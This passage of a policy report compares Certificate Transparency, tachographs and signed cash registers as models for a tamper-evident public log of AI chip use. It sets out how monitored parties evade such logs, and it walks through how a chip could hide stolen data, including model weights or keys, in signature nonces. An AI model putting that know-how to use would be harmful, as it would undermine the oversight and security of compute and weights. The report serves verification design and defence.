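The designers relied on readers to compare checkpoints (the fourth row), as an IETF draft edited by Laurie describes, but in practice readers have done little of this. Google does much of the checking instead. It promises in its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* to check that logs are append-only and consistent from every point of view, and Acer describes a Google monitor that runs such checks continuously. But a dishonest log keeper who could recognise that monitor's requests could still present a split view without being caught.

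### What browsers audit now

Asking a log about every certificate a browser receives would tell the log's operator which sites the user visits, so Chrome audits only a small sample. It began in 2021 with people who had chosen a stronger security setting that shares more data with Google. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) announced a plan to include everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites. *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (DeBlasio, 2023) confirmed that people who have switched it off still get no auditing.

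*Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024) describes how Chrome audits certificate timestamps, based on details from Chrome's engineers. The browser samples one connection in 10,000 and picks one of the certificate's timestamps. If the timestamp isn't on a stored list of 1,024 common ones, the browser asks Google about it without fully identifying it. The browser sends a full report only if that lookup fails, and no ordinary user's browser will ever send more than three. The engineers expect most users' browsers to perform few audits or none.

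This sampling has caught faults, including timestamps from the Sabre 2025h1 log for certificates that were missing from it. But DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that sampling isn't effective against a targeted attack. If one in 10,000 connections is sampled, an unlogged certificate used for a million connections would turn up in about 100 samples. If an attacker used it for only 100 connections, the chance of sampling it even once would be about 1 per cent. Sampling therefore protects least against attacks on selected people, such as the 2011 Gmail attack that prompted the logs.

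Sampling more often would reduce users' privacy somewhat. Lehmkuhl pointed out that most visits go to popular sites, so a partial lookup usually narrows the possibilities to about two sites. DeBlasio agreed that Google's analysis had missed this, but thought the harm was small because Chrome samples so rarely. Lehmkuhl suggested checking popular sites much more often, using existing cryptographic methods that look up an entry without revealing which one. Heimberger found in *SCT Auditing* that other browsers' practices vary and that some do no auditing.

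### Logs that failed

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's useful life. In six cases a log never included a certificate it had issued a timestamp for, and in five others it included the certificate late. Four logs signed inconsistent checkpoints, which a split view would also produce. The causes included a test log that shared a key with a real one and a botched recovery from a database problem. Ayer attributes none of the failures to deliberate fraud by a log's keeper, although he marks four causes as unknown and probably technical.

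*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how a single wrong bit caused a log called Yeti 2022 to fail. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor raised an alert because the root it computed from the log's first 65,569,149 entries didn't match the signed one. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. One bit of that entry's hash had flipped before the log's server signed the checkpoint, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

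DigiCert, which ran the log, could not repair it. DigiCert could not find an entry that matched the faulty hash, and signing a corrected root for the same number of entries would have produced two conflicting checkpoints, which monitors treat as evidence of tampering. The log stopped accepting entries, and browsers phased it out. No website stopped working, because each certificate also had a timestamp from at least one other log.

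The previous year, DigiCert had lost another log, CT2, to an intruder. Rowley (2020) reported in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* on 3 May 2020 that the break-in had happened the night before, through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. The intruder could have obtained the log's signing key but was running other programs on the machines and didn't seem to know the key was accessible. DigiCert couldn't prove whether the intruder had taken the key, so Rowley advised everyone to assume so.

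Chrome retired the log on 19 May. Timestamps dated before 4 May still counted towards the number a certificate needed, but each certificate now also needed one from a log in good standing. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explained that rejecting all of CT2's timestamps would have broken millions of certificates. It added that Chrome can't tell an accident from deliberate misbehaviour, so it responds to nearly all log failures in the same way. This policy is harsh on honest log keepers, but it spares Google from judging their motives. It is workable only because losing one log does little damage.

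### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. Anyone who impersonated it could see which sites people look up and send them to false ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address.

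All twelve certificates were in public logs, but the problem became public only on 1 September 2025, when someone posted about it on the forum Hacker News, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first one. Fina had revoked that certificate after 33 minutes, but another, issued in May 2025, was not revoked for over 100 days.

Cloudflare keeps logs itself and runs a monitor that warns its customers about certificates they didn't request. In Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company gives three reasons for missing these:

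- Its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses.
- Even if it had, Cloudflare had not set up good enough filters, and its staff could not review by hand all the certificates issued for its many names.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Cloudflare's staff also misjudged two private reports, on 2 and 3 September, before a message to a public mailing list reached the right team. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. To misuse one, an attacker would have needed its private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not by default.

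Cloudflare calls the discovery of the certificates for 1.1.1.1 lucky. Most software that looks up website names doesn't require timestamps, so it could have accepted the certificates even if they had never appeared in a log.

### The move to static logs

Certificate Transparency has outgrown its original design. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013, according to Aas. Under RFC 6962, a log's server answers individual queries from a database. To keep the databases manageable, Let's Encrypt divides its logs by certificate expiry date, but the data for six months still takes up 7 to 10 terabytes. People trying to download an entire log have repeatedly overloaded the database, and a test log failed when it reached the database's size limit.

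A *static log* stores the tree as ordinary files, each containing up to 256 entries or hashes. Full files never change, so any web server can copy and deliver them with little computation. The log's server adds an entry to the tree before it signs the timestamp, so the authority waits a few seconds longer, but the timestamp states the entry's position in the log.

*Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced in February 2025 that Chrome would accept timestamps from static logs if each certificate also had one from an older log. By November, three organisations offered approved static logs, and *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed dropping that condition. Chrome's current policy no longer includes it. Let's Encrypt planned to close its older logs to new entries on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026.

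The new design should prevent many of the accidents on Ayer's list. Logs still need auditing, because a dishonest operator can sign a timestamp with an invented position and never publish the entry. Chrome also allows a static log up to a minute to make an entry available.

### Certificates that contain their own proof

The next design replaces the promise with an inclusion proof. With a *Merkle Tree Certificate*, the authority puts a batch of certificates into a public tree and signs only the checkpoint. The website sends the browser a proof that its certificate is in the tree. As Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) explains, an authority cannot issue such a certificate without logging it.

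The main reason for the change is that signatures that resist quantum computers are much larger than current ones, and a secure connection today involves several signatures, including those on the timestamps. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply swapping in the larger signatures would push the opening exchange between browser and website past 10 kilobytes and break about 5 per cent of connections. By contrast, an inclusion proof for a tree of a million certificates needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

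The small certificate is not available immediately. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects each site to have one certificate that works as soon as it is issued and the small, faster one, which typically follows a couple of hours later. An authority could also show one browser a tree that nobody else sees, so the design still needs countersigners, which do the same job as witnesses.

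Google and Cloudflare are testing the new certificates on real traffic, with a conventional certificate as a backup for each one. Let's Encrypt chose the design in June 2026. Cloudflare is setting up its own authority, which will issue the certificates from early 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Google plans to admit other authorities in the third quarter of 2027. Stephanie (2026), in *Google Chrome sets March 15 deadline for major cryptographic overhaul*, reports that Chrome will also stop trusting authorities' keys that use P-256, a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, on 15 March 2027.

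### Why public logging worked

Browser makers enforce Certificate Transparency. The design was available in 2013, but Chrome didn't require it for all new certificates until 2018. After that, certificates from an authority that refused to log them would have failed for many visitors to its customers' websites. Browser makers could impose this requirement without a treaty or a new law because they already decided which authorities to trust.

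It also helps that certificates are not secret, since a public website sends its certificate to anyone who connects. Publication does have a downside for some companies, because a certificate for an internal server can reveal the server's name to competitors and intruders. But it doesn't reveal what the server is doing, which is what an operator of AI chips would most want to keep private.

A forged certificate names the site it imitates, so the owner of bakery.example can search the log for that name without understanding the other entries. The owner also has a reason to check the results. Cloudflare had the same reason and ran its own monitor, but it still overlooked twelve certificates that outsiders eventually noticed. A false "idle" record from an AI chip would be harder to catch, because it wouldn't name anyone with a reason to dispute it.

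## Designing a public log of AI chip use

A public log of AI chip use would need its own version of each condition that made Certificate Transparency work.

| What the log needs | Website certificates | AI chip use |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who refuses what isn't logged | Browsers, at every visit | Possibly chipmakers, cloud providers, export authorities or treaty parties |
| Readers | Site owners, monitoring services and researchers | A regulator or rival state with the right to see the contents |
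| Someone whom a bad entry harms | The owner of the imitated site | Rival states and the public, whom the entry doesn't name |
| Contents fit to publish | The whole certificate | Perhaps only hashes and rounded totals |

Browsers can enforce the logging of web certificates because a certificate is useless unless browsers accept it. A chip training a model in its owner's building needs only electricity and data, so whoever enforces logging has to control something else the operator wants, such as next year's chips or permission to import them.

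Cloud customers are the closest match for a website's owner. If a company rents 1,000 chips for a week and the provider logs them as idle, the company could notice the false entry by comparing the log with its bill. But there is no customer to complain if the provider is training its own model, and a customer who ordered the prohibited work won't complain either. A rival state has a stronger reason to check the log, but unlike a website's owner, it has no name to search for. It would have to judge whether 5,000 busy chips were running the chatbot that the operator declared.

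Publishing the log's contents is harder still, because they can reveal sensitive information. Activity levels show how much business a cloud company is doing. The number of chips working together and the length of the job give a rough idea of a new model's size. At a military site, a sudden rise in activity could give warning of an operation.

### Hashes, delays and totals

The operator could publish only hashes, with a random number in each record to stop others from guessing its contents, and reveal individual records when the verifier asks for them. But the operator could claim to have lost a record it didn't want to reveal, and the verifier couldn't reconstruct it from the hash. A treaty could remove that excuse by counting every record the operator fails to reveal as ten minutes of full activity.

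Hashes also reveal how many records there are and when each one appeared. If chips wrote a record only at the start and end of a job, a competitor who saw 20,000 hashes appear within a minute and another 20,000 appear 60 days later could infer that 20,000 chips had worked together for 60 days. On H100s that would be 1.2 million chip-days, about 40 times Shavit's estimate for training PaLM, and the competitor could expect a new model soon.

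The chips in the example cluster avoid this by writing a record of the same size every ten minutes, even when idle. Outsiders could still count the chips, see when new ones arrive and notice when some go silent. Publishing one root for the whole cluster hides these details until the operator has to prove something to an outsider. An inclusion proof of 17 hashes shows that the tree holds between 65,537 and 131,072 records. The operator can conceal the real number by adding dummy records so that all 131,072 places are always filled, which adds about a megabyte of hashes per interval. The verifier then needs a private list of the places that belong to real chips, because otherwise the operator could pass off a busy chip's place as a dummy.

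Publishing records after a delay protects information that is sensitive only for a while. An operator could publish each record's hash immediately and the record itself six months later, when competitors would gain little from knowing how full the data centre had been. But the delay also postpones detection. If a three-month training run began in January, the public would see its first records in July, three months after the run ended. A verifier who hopes to stop such a run needs to see the records sooner, under a promise of confidentiality.

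The operator could also publish only totals, such as the cluster's activity for a month. Each hash in the tree would carry the sum of the activity below it, much like the summaries in Crosby and Wallach's design, and a verifier could open branches at random to check the addition. Rounding the totals would protect the operator, but would also let it hide work from anyone who sees only the totals. The cluster has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a total rounded to the nearest per cent could be off by 360,000 chip-hours. That is 15,000 H100-days, four times Shavit's estimate for GPT-3. Totals can also reveal more than intended. If a cloud company publishes one figure for all its customers and another for all except the government, anyone can subtract one from the other to find the government's use.

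A closed log would let rival parties read each other's records while the public sees very little. Under the New START nuclear treaty, for example, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed data twice a year, while official summaries gave the public three totals for each side. Rival parties have the motive and expertise to look for violations. But outsiders can't tell whether the parties are overlooking a violation for diplomatic reasons, and each party will learn things that the AI treaty doesn't concern, such as when a rival's data centres are busiest.

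These choices work best together. The operator could publish a checkpoint every ten minutes and rounded totals after a few months, but let only the treaty parties open records. Public checkpoints would also help the parties detect a split view.

### Messages hidden in signatures

Hashes and signatures look random, so a chip's maker could have designed the chip to leak secrets through them. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, studied this problem while working on sensors for monitoring nuclear treaties.

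One plan was to put seismometers in a rival country to detect underground nuclear tests. The monitoring side needed to know that the host had not altered the readings. The host needed to read every message before it left, to check that the sensor was sending only seismic data. Encryption would have kept the host from reading the messages, but a readable message with a signature seemed to satisfy both sides.

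Simmons found in 1978 that a signature could hide a message, through what he called a *subliminal channel*. The United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union verify how many of 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles without learning which ones. The Soviet side would accept only messages with signatures that the Americans could not forge. Simmons showed that these signatures could carry extra bits that the Americans could not detect. Ten bits are enough to tell 1,000 silos apart, so the system could have revealed where the missiles were.

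The elliptic-curve signatures of an H100 have room for one. To sign a record, the chip picks a secret random number k. Each choice of k gives a different signature, and all of them are valid. A dishonest designer could exploit this as follows:

1. The designer keeps a copy of the chip's private key, x.
2. The chip encrypts up to about 48 bytes of stolen data, so that they look random, and uses the result as k.
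3. The chip signs the record. The operator reads the record, checks the signature and finds nothing wrong.
4. The designer obtains the signature and calculates k.

The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. If h is the hash of the record and n is a fixed number belonging to the curve, the chip computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rx) mod n

and the designer, who knows everything in this equation except k, rearranges it:

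k = s⁻¹(h + rx) mod n

A slower method doesn't require a copy of the key. The chip signs the same record repeatedly with different values of k until the last eight bits of the signature match the byte it is sending. This takes 256 attempts on average, and anyone who knows to check those bits can read the byte.

If all 14.4 million of the cluster's daily signatures left the building, the faster method could leak 691 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of model weights would take about four years, but a single signature can hold a 32-byte encryption key. The operator can reduce the risk by keeping the chips' signatures inside and releasing only checkpoints signed by its own server. But a verifier who wants to check individual records will still need the chips' signatures.

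Some signature standards require the signer to calculate k from the private key and the message instead of choosing it at random, but the operator can't confirm that the chip did this without the private key. It's safer to use a *unique signature* scheme, in which each record has only one valid signature under a given public key, so the chip can't hide a message in the signature. RSA with fixed padding has this property if the key is well formed. So does BLS, a newer scheme whose signatures can be as short as 48 bytes.

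A quantum computer could break both. SLH-DSA, the hash-based scheme that suits long-lived chips, lets a dishonest signer choose at least 16 bytes of each signature. Elliptic-curve signatures allow another remedy, which some makers of Bitcoin hardware wallets already use. The signing device commits to its own random number, the host supplies a second one, and the host checks that the signature uses both numbers.

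A dishonest chip could also hide data in the random number in each record, so the operator should supply that number. The chip could still leak one bit per record by reporting 96 per cent activity instead of 97. That amounts to only 18 bytes per chip per day, and rounding the figures to the nearest ten per cent would make this easier to notice.

### Apple's log of server software

The closest system in use to a public log of AI chip use is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple puts a hash of every software image that runs on the servers into a public, append-only log. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging the hash, and offers researchers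 up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

Apple's log meets all the conditions that made certificate logging work. The phone refuses unlogged servers, researchers read the log, phone owners have private data at stake, and Apple is willing to publish the software. These conditions hold partly because the log doesn't show how the servers are used, including how many requests they handle or what the requests are about. Apple designed the servers to delete a request's data after answering it and to keep no general-purpose logs. A phone can show its owner a list of the requests it has sent, but that list is private.

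A log of firmware would be useful for AI chips too. If a chipmaker secretly signed firmware that let a favoured customer write false records, a verifier could reject the firmware because its hash was not in the public log. But, like attestation, the log wouldn't show how anyone uses the chip. Apple's method of enforcement wouldn't work here either, because an Apple server needs data from a phone, which the phone can withhold, whereas an operator training its own model already has the data it needs.

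### Who could make operators take part

A chipmaker can set conditions when it sells or supports chips. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets them prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and also monitors the chips' health.

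NVIDIA has this power because its chips are scarce. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that the company asks neoclouds for a list of customers and their needs before allocating any chips. It can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. NVIDIA could also require usage logs before allocating chips, but it would have less influence over an operator that already had enough chips or could buy them elsewhere.

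Cloud providers already know who rents their chips and for how long, because they bill for it. A US rule that took effect on 19 November gives some of them a legal reason to track this too. According to Faisal, the rule requires overseas data centres to get a licence if they supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. If these are the points used in existing US export rules, an H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A tamper-evident record of which customer had which chips would help a provider show that it had stayed below the limit.

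Export authorities can make logging a condition of a licence, and some businesses would accept that. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells NVIDIA hardware in Malaysia, complained to Martin that honest customers there face a new layer of compliance. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. Certificate authorities accepted logging for much the same reason. However, an export authority cannot impose this condition on chips that stay in its own country, or on smugglers, who don't apply for licences.

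Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His proposal is closer to the browsers' rule. If the check also required an up-to-date log, a chip with missing records could not connect.

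Countries would need a treaty to extend logging to each other's domestic and military chips. The parties would probably have to accept the same obligations and design the log together. China has already objected to American chip controls and would have little reason to trust records that only the United States could interpret.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for tracking AI chips concerns where they are, not how their owners use them. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, which has continued despite export controls. One estimate puts the number of advanced chips smuggled there in 2024 and 2025 at more than 450,000, according to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

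The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). By July, Senate leaders were preparing to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the bills' chances had improved after news linking NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

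Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last one the sponsors needed to attach them to the defense bill, Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

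The fullest recent version is the one that Huizenga offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed addition to the House's defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of verifying that exported AI chips had not gone to forbidden countries. The department could choose from several methods:

- periodic inspections or inventories on site;
- statements from a reliable company that it can account for all the chips;
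- *ping-based* checks, which time signals between the chip and trusted servers;
- other methods that give similar confidence.

The department could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering. The text does not call for a record of the work a chip does.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposes the bill. SIA (2026) called the on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushing to require them could damage trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry groups asked Congress to evaluate the technology with NIST before requiring it. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but objects that a government mandate would look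 like US control over American AI technology.

The claim that tracking may be infeasible has become harder to defend. According to Newsroom America, Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the measures, though they put nothing in writing and the company did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers also suggests that large-scale tracking is practical. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that calls the new programme a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

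It is less certain how well tracking would withstand a determined smuggler. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, compared five kinds of location check. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise warned that pings have serious limitations and recommended supplementing them with inspections.

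The bill's lead sponsors concede that no tool is foolproof. In a letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2026), they argue that location checks would let American companies sell chips with more confidence and open new markets. Huizenga's version also addresses some of the industry's concerns. The Commerce Department would have to consult security experts and report to Congress before issuing a final rule, and the bill would not direct it to require hardware changes or a remote "kill switch". The objection about trust is harder to answer, and it would apply even more strongly to usage logs because they could reveal a foreign customer's business as well as its location.

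Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. Huizenga's version would give the department two years to assess possible improvements and up to two more to require them.

A register of exported chips would be useful for a later usage log, because a verifier must know which chips should report. But Huizenga's version exempts chips inside the United States, so the register would leave out the chips in American data centres, which a rival state would most want to check.

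## Signed records in their owners' hands: tachographs and cash registers

Tachographs and cash registers show what happens when a law requires signed records of how people use a machine, unlike the Chip Security Act, which concerns where chips are. EU law makes hauliers keep signed records of their drivers' hours, and Austria and Germany make shops keep signed records of their sales. In each case, someone who could profit from a false record holds the recording device.

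### How a lorry records its driver's hours

Under the rules in the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), a lorry driver may normally drive for nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel. Staff account for 30 to 40 per cent of a haulier's operating costs, so a company that ignores the limits can undercut honest competitors, according to the Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011).

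A *tachograph* is a device in the cab that records the vehicle's speed and whether its driver is driving, doing other work or resting. Older models scratched a waxed paper disc. Vehicles registered since May 2006 have a digital one, which works like this:

1. A motion sensor on the gearbox detects turning parts and sends a signal along a cable to the recorder in the cab.
2. The driver inserts a personal smart card, which tells the recorder who is driving.
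3. The recorder stores the driver's activity in its own memory and on the card.
4. When an officer or the employer copies the data, the recorder or card signs the copy.

An approved workshop seals the sensor to the gearbox and pairs it with the recorder. The two devices check each other's identity so that nobody can substitute another sensor without being detected. At the roadside, an officer reads the card and the recorder, inspects any seals within reach, and looks for impossible events, such as a lorry stopping instantly from motorway speed.

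### Magnets, borrowed cards and bribed fitters

Hauliers often cheated when tachograph records were kept on paper. Anderson's *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* breaks down 1,060 British convictions from that period, 854 of drivers and 206 of haulage companies.

| Method | Drivers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting procedures, for example by swapping charts | 68% | 71% |
| Interfering with the sensor signal or power supply | 25% | 21% |
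| Altering the tachograph itself | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled and similar devices | Under 1% | Under 1% |

In one common fraud, which needed no tools, a driver from Southampton and another from Dundee would meet halfway, at Penrith, swap lorries, put in fresh charts and drive home. Their charts made it look as if each had rested overnight in Penrith between the two legs, although they had driven both in a day. Companies also bribed workshop fitters to wind a seal's wire the wrong way, so that it loosened instead of breaking when someone unscrewed the sensor.

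Digital tachographs did not end this kind of cheating. A magnet beside the sensor can stop it from detecting the gearbox's rotation. The genuine sensor then reports no movement, and the recorder stores and later signs a false period of rest. Two networks of European traffic police and transport inspectors told the European Commission that magnets and similar devices made up about 30 per cent of tachograph offences. The networks attributed about 40 per cent of tachograph fraud to the misuse of driver cards. Some drivers borrowed a card, and others reported theirs lost or stolen to get a second one.

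The seals were weak too. EU law set no minimum standard for them, and anyone could buy fakes online. Some hauliers owned the workshops that calibrated their tachographs. Audits seldom caught dishonest workshops, so Dutch inspectors sometimes arrived straight after a calibration and asked for a repeat.

Recent cases follow the same pattern. Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026) reports that in October, inspectors in The Hague caught a driver using someone else's card. In November, Danish police fined a driver about €14,500 for using an illegal tachograph and making 16 trips without inserting a card, according to Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026).

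Trans.info's *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine* describes a hidden switch in a lorry less than two weeks old. The switch made the tachograph record rest at 0 km/h while the lorry was moving, and disabled the anti-lock brakes because the vehicle's systems treated the lorry as parked. Officers noticed irregular driving times, and measurements of power consumption showed that someone had modified the control unit. Police said they had caught the same company doing the same thing in July. The company denied the allegations but paid the €30,000.

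### How often officers find manipulation

In 2007 and 2008, officers across the EU made about nine million roadside checks and found about 300,000 offences involving tachographs, or about 3 for every 100 checks. British authorities reported fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20 per cent of their checks.

The European Commission's *32nd report from the Commission on the implementation of the social legislation* (2024) reports 3.56 million vehicles checked at the roadside and 1.53 million offences for 2021 and 2022. In the accompanying document, the Commission classes 6 per cent of those offences as misuse or manipulation of the tachograph, up from 4 per cent in the previous two years. That is about 92,000 offences, or 2.6 for every 100 vehicles checked, although one vehicle can account for several.

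These figures depend heavily on how thoroughly officers check. The number of recording-equipment offences found during inspections at companies' premises rose from 26,926 to 192,810 in two years, and dishonesty among hauliers is very unlikely to have risen that much. The Netherlands, which had greatly expanded its checks at premises, classed 35 per cent of its roadside offences as misuse or manipulation. Meanwhile, the number of officers in the EU trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081.

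The true rate of cheating could be much higher. Informed people in Britain told Anderson that 5 to 10 per cent of drivers were persistent offenders and that about half offended occasionally. But officers often pick vehicles that look suspicious, so offenders may be more common among the lorries they stop than on the road as a whole.

### The second-generation smart tachograph

An earlier Commission report, summarised by the European Parliament, cited the rise in detected manipulation as a reason to introduce a more tamper-proof "smart" tachograph quickly. New vehicles have had to carry one since June 2019 and an improved second version since August 2023.

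The second version adds independent evidence about the vehicle's movements. It automatically records border crossings and the vehicle's position during loading and unloading. It also authenticates the satellite signals it uses for positioning, which makes them harder to fake. In a 2023 leaflet, the manufacturer VDO instructs workshops to test an additional, independent motion sensor inside the recorder. If a driver puts a magnet on the gearbox sensor, the other sensor still detects that the lorry is moving, and the mismatch is evidence of tampering.

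*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) also allows officers to check a passing lorry by radio for signs of manipulation and use the result to decide whether to stop it.

The published figures can't show whether any of this reduced cheating. Only 2 per cent of the vehicles checked at the roadside in 2021 and 2022 had a smart tachograph, and its second version was not yet compulsory.

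### Chained receipts in Austria, signed transactions in Germany

Shopkeepers who want to evade tax can delete sales from an ordinary electronic register after closing time. Austria and Germany introduced cryptography to expose such deletions.

Austria's cash register ordinance, the *Registrierkassensicherheitsverordnung* (Bundesministerium für Finanzen, 2015), requires registers to use a *signature unit*, such as a smart card. For each sale, the register adds the amount to a running total called the *turnover counter*. The unit then signs the sale's details together with the encrypted total and a value derived from the previous receipt's signature. The receipt carries the signed data and the signature in machine-readable form, such as a QR code. Encrypting the total prevents competitors from reading a business's turnover off a receipt.

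According to WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce, the owner must check the signature and the encrypted counter on a first "start receipt", then print, check and keep another receipt at the end of each year. An inspector can ask for a zero-euro receipt, check its signature, and then ask for the whole log to see whether the links and totals agree.

Germany requires a certified security module for cash registers. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Einführung des § 146a AO* (2019) tells tax offices how to apply the law, which dates from December 2016. The module itself sets the time and a consecutive number for each transaction, so a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering. A transaction starts when staff begin entering an order, and cancelled orders are also recorded. A waiter therefore can't enter a meal, take the cash and cancel the order without leaving a record.

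The Austrian design relies more on the register. An owner who controls the register's software could have the signature unit sign a complete replacement chain, much as an operator of AI chips could recompute hashes. The new chain would conflict with any receipts customers had kept.

### The sale that nobody enters

Suppose a café serves four customers and the owner never enters the third sale.

| Customer | Pays | Receipt | Turnover counter |
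|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4 | No. 1 | €4 |
| 2 | €6 | No. 2 | €10 |
| 3 | €5 | None | €10 |
| 4 | €3 | No. 3 | €13 |

Receipts 1, 2 and 3 link together correctly, and the total matches the recorded sales. If the owner instead deleted receipt 2 in the evening, receipt 3 would no longer link to the receipt before it, and the counter would jump by €9 for a €3 sale. The cryptography exposes the deletion but not the omission, because the third customer's sale was never entered in the register. An inspector who counted the cash would find €5 too much, unless the owner had already pocketed it.

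Customers can help because they know the sale took place. Both countries require shops to issue receipts, and Austria also requires customers to take them out of the shop. A customer who pays and gets no receipt has witnessed a possible offence, but few have a reason to report it. A German draft amendment, *Referentenentwurf KassenSichV*, added two details to receipts so that inspectors could verify them away from the shop.

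Inspectors can also pose as customers, then look for their purchases in the log. If a café left out one sale in ten at random, inspectors who made 20 test purchases would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Test purchases won't catch a careful owner who omits only sales to regulars who never want a receipt.

Some German businesses did not have to keep signed records. The 2016 law let shops continue to use an open cash drawer instead of a register, and the finance ministry's original ordinance left out taximeters and vending machines. An amendment later extended it to EU-standard taximeters, at an estimated cost to businesses of €46 million initially and €2.8 million a year afterwards.

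The effect on tax revenue is hard to isolate in either country because other things changed at the same time. Austria made registers compulsory in 2016, when it also changed some VAT rates, and Germany introduced security modules in 2020, when the pandemic began and VAT was temporarily cut. The evidence for the value of customers' receipts is better. The economist Joana Naritomi studied a scheme in São Paulo, Brazil, that gave shoppers tax rebates and lottery tickets for receipts carrying their taxpayer number. She estimated that it raised retailers' reported revenue by at least 21 per cent over four years.

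### Do owners attack the cryptography?

The tachograph cases support the view that owners mostly falsify the input or omit the entry. In 2011 the European Commission thought the tachograph's ageing encryption might allow manipulation in future, while magnets and similar devices made for manipulating tachographs were already on sale. The card problems it described at greatest length involved genuine cards that drivers had borrowed or obtained twice, rather than the wholesale forgery that Anderson had warned smart cards would cause. It mentioned manipulated cards only briefly, noting that they were harder to detect.

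There is less evidence from cash registers, and it rests mainly on owners' incentives. An owner who can hide a sale by not entering it has little reason to extract a signing key.

Detected cases could still be misleading, because officers mostly catch what they can see. Only six of the British convictions involved radio-controlled or similar devices, yet intelligence suggested that their use was becoming widespread. The devices were small and easy to hide, and a sealed tachograph seemed to be working correctly even though its record did not match the police's speed readings. A record signed with a stolen key would be even harder to recognise because its signature would be valid. The small number of known forgeries is therefore weak evidence that forgery is rare.

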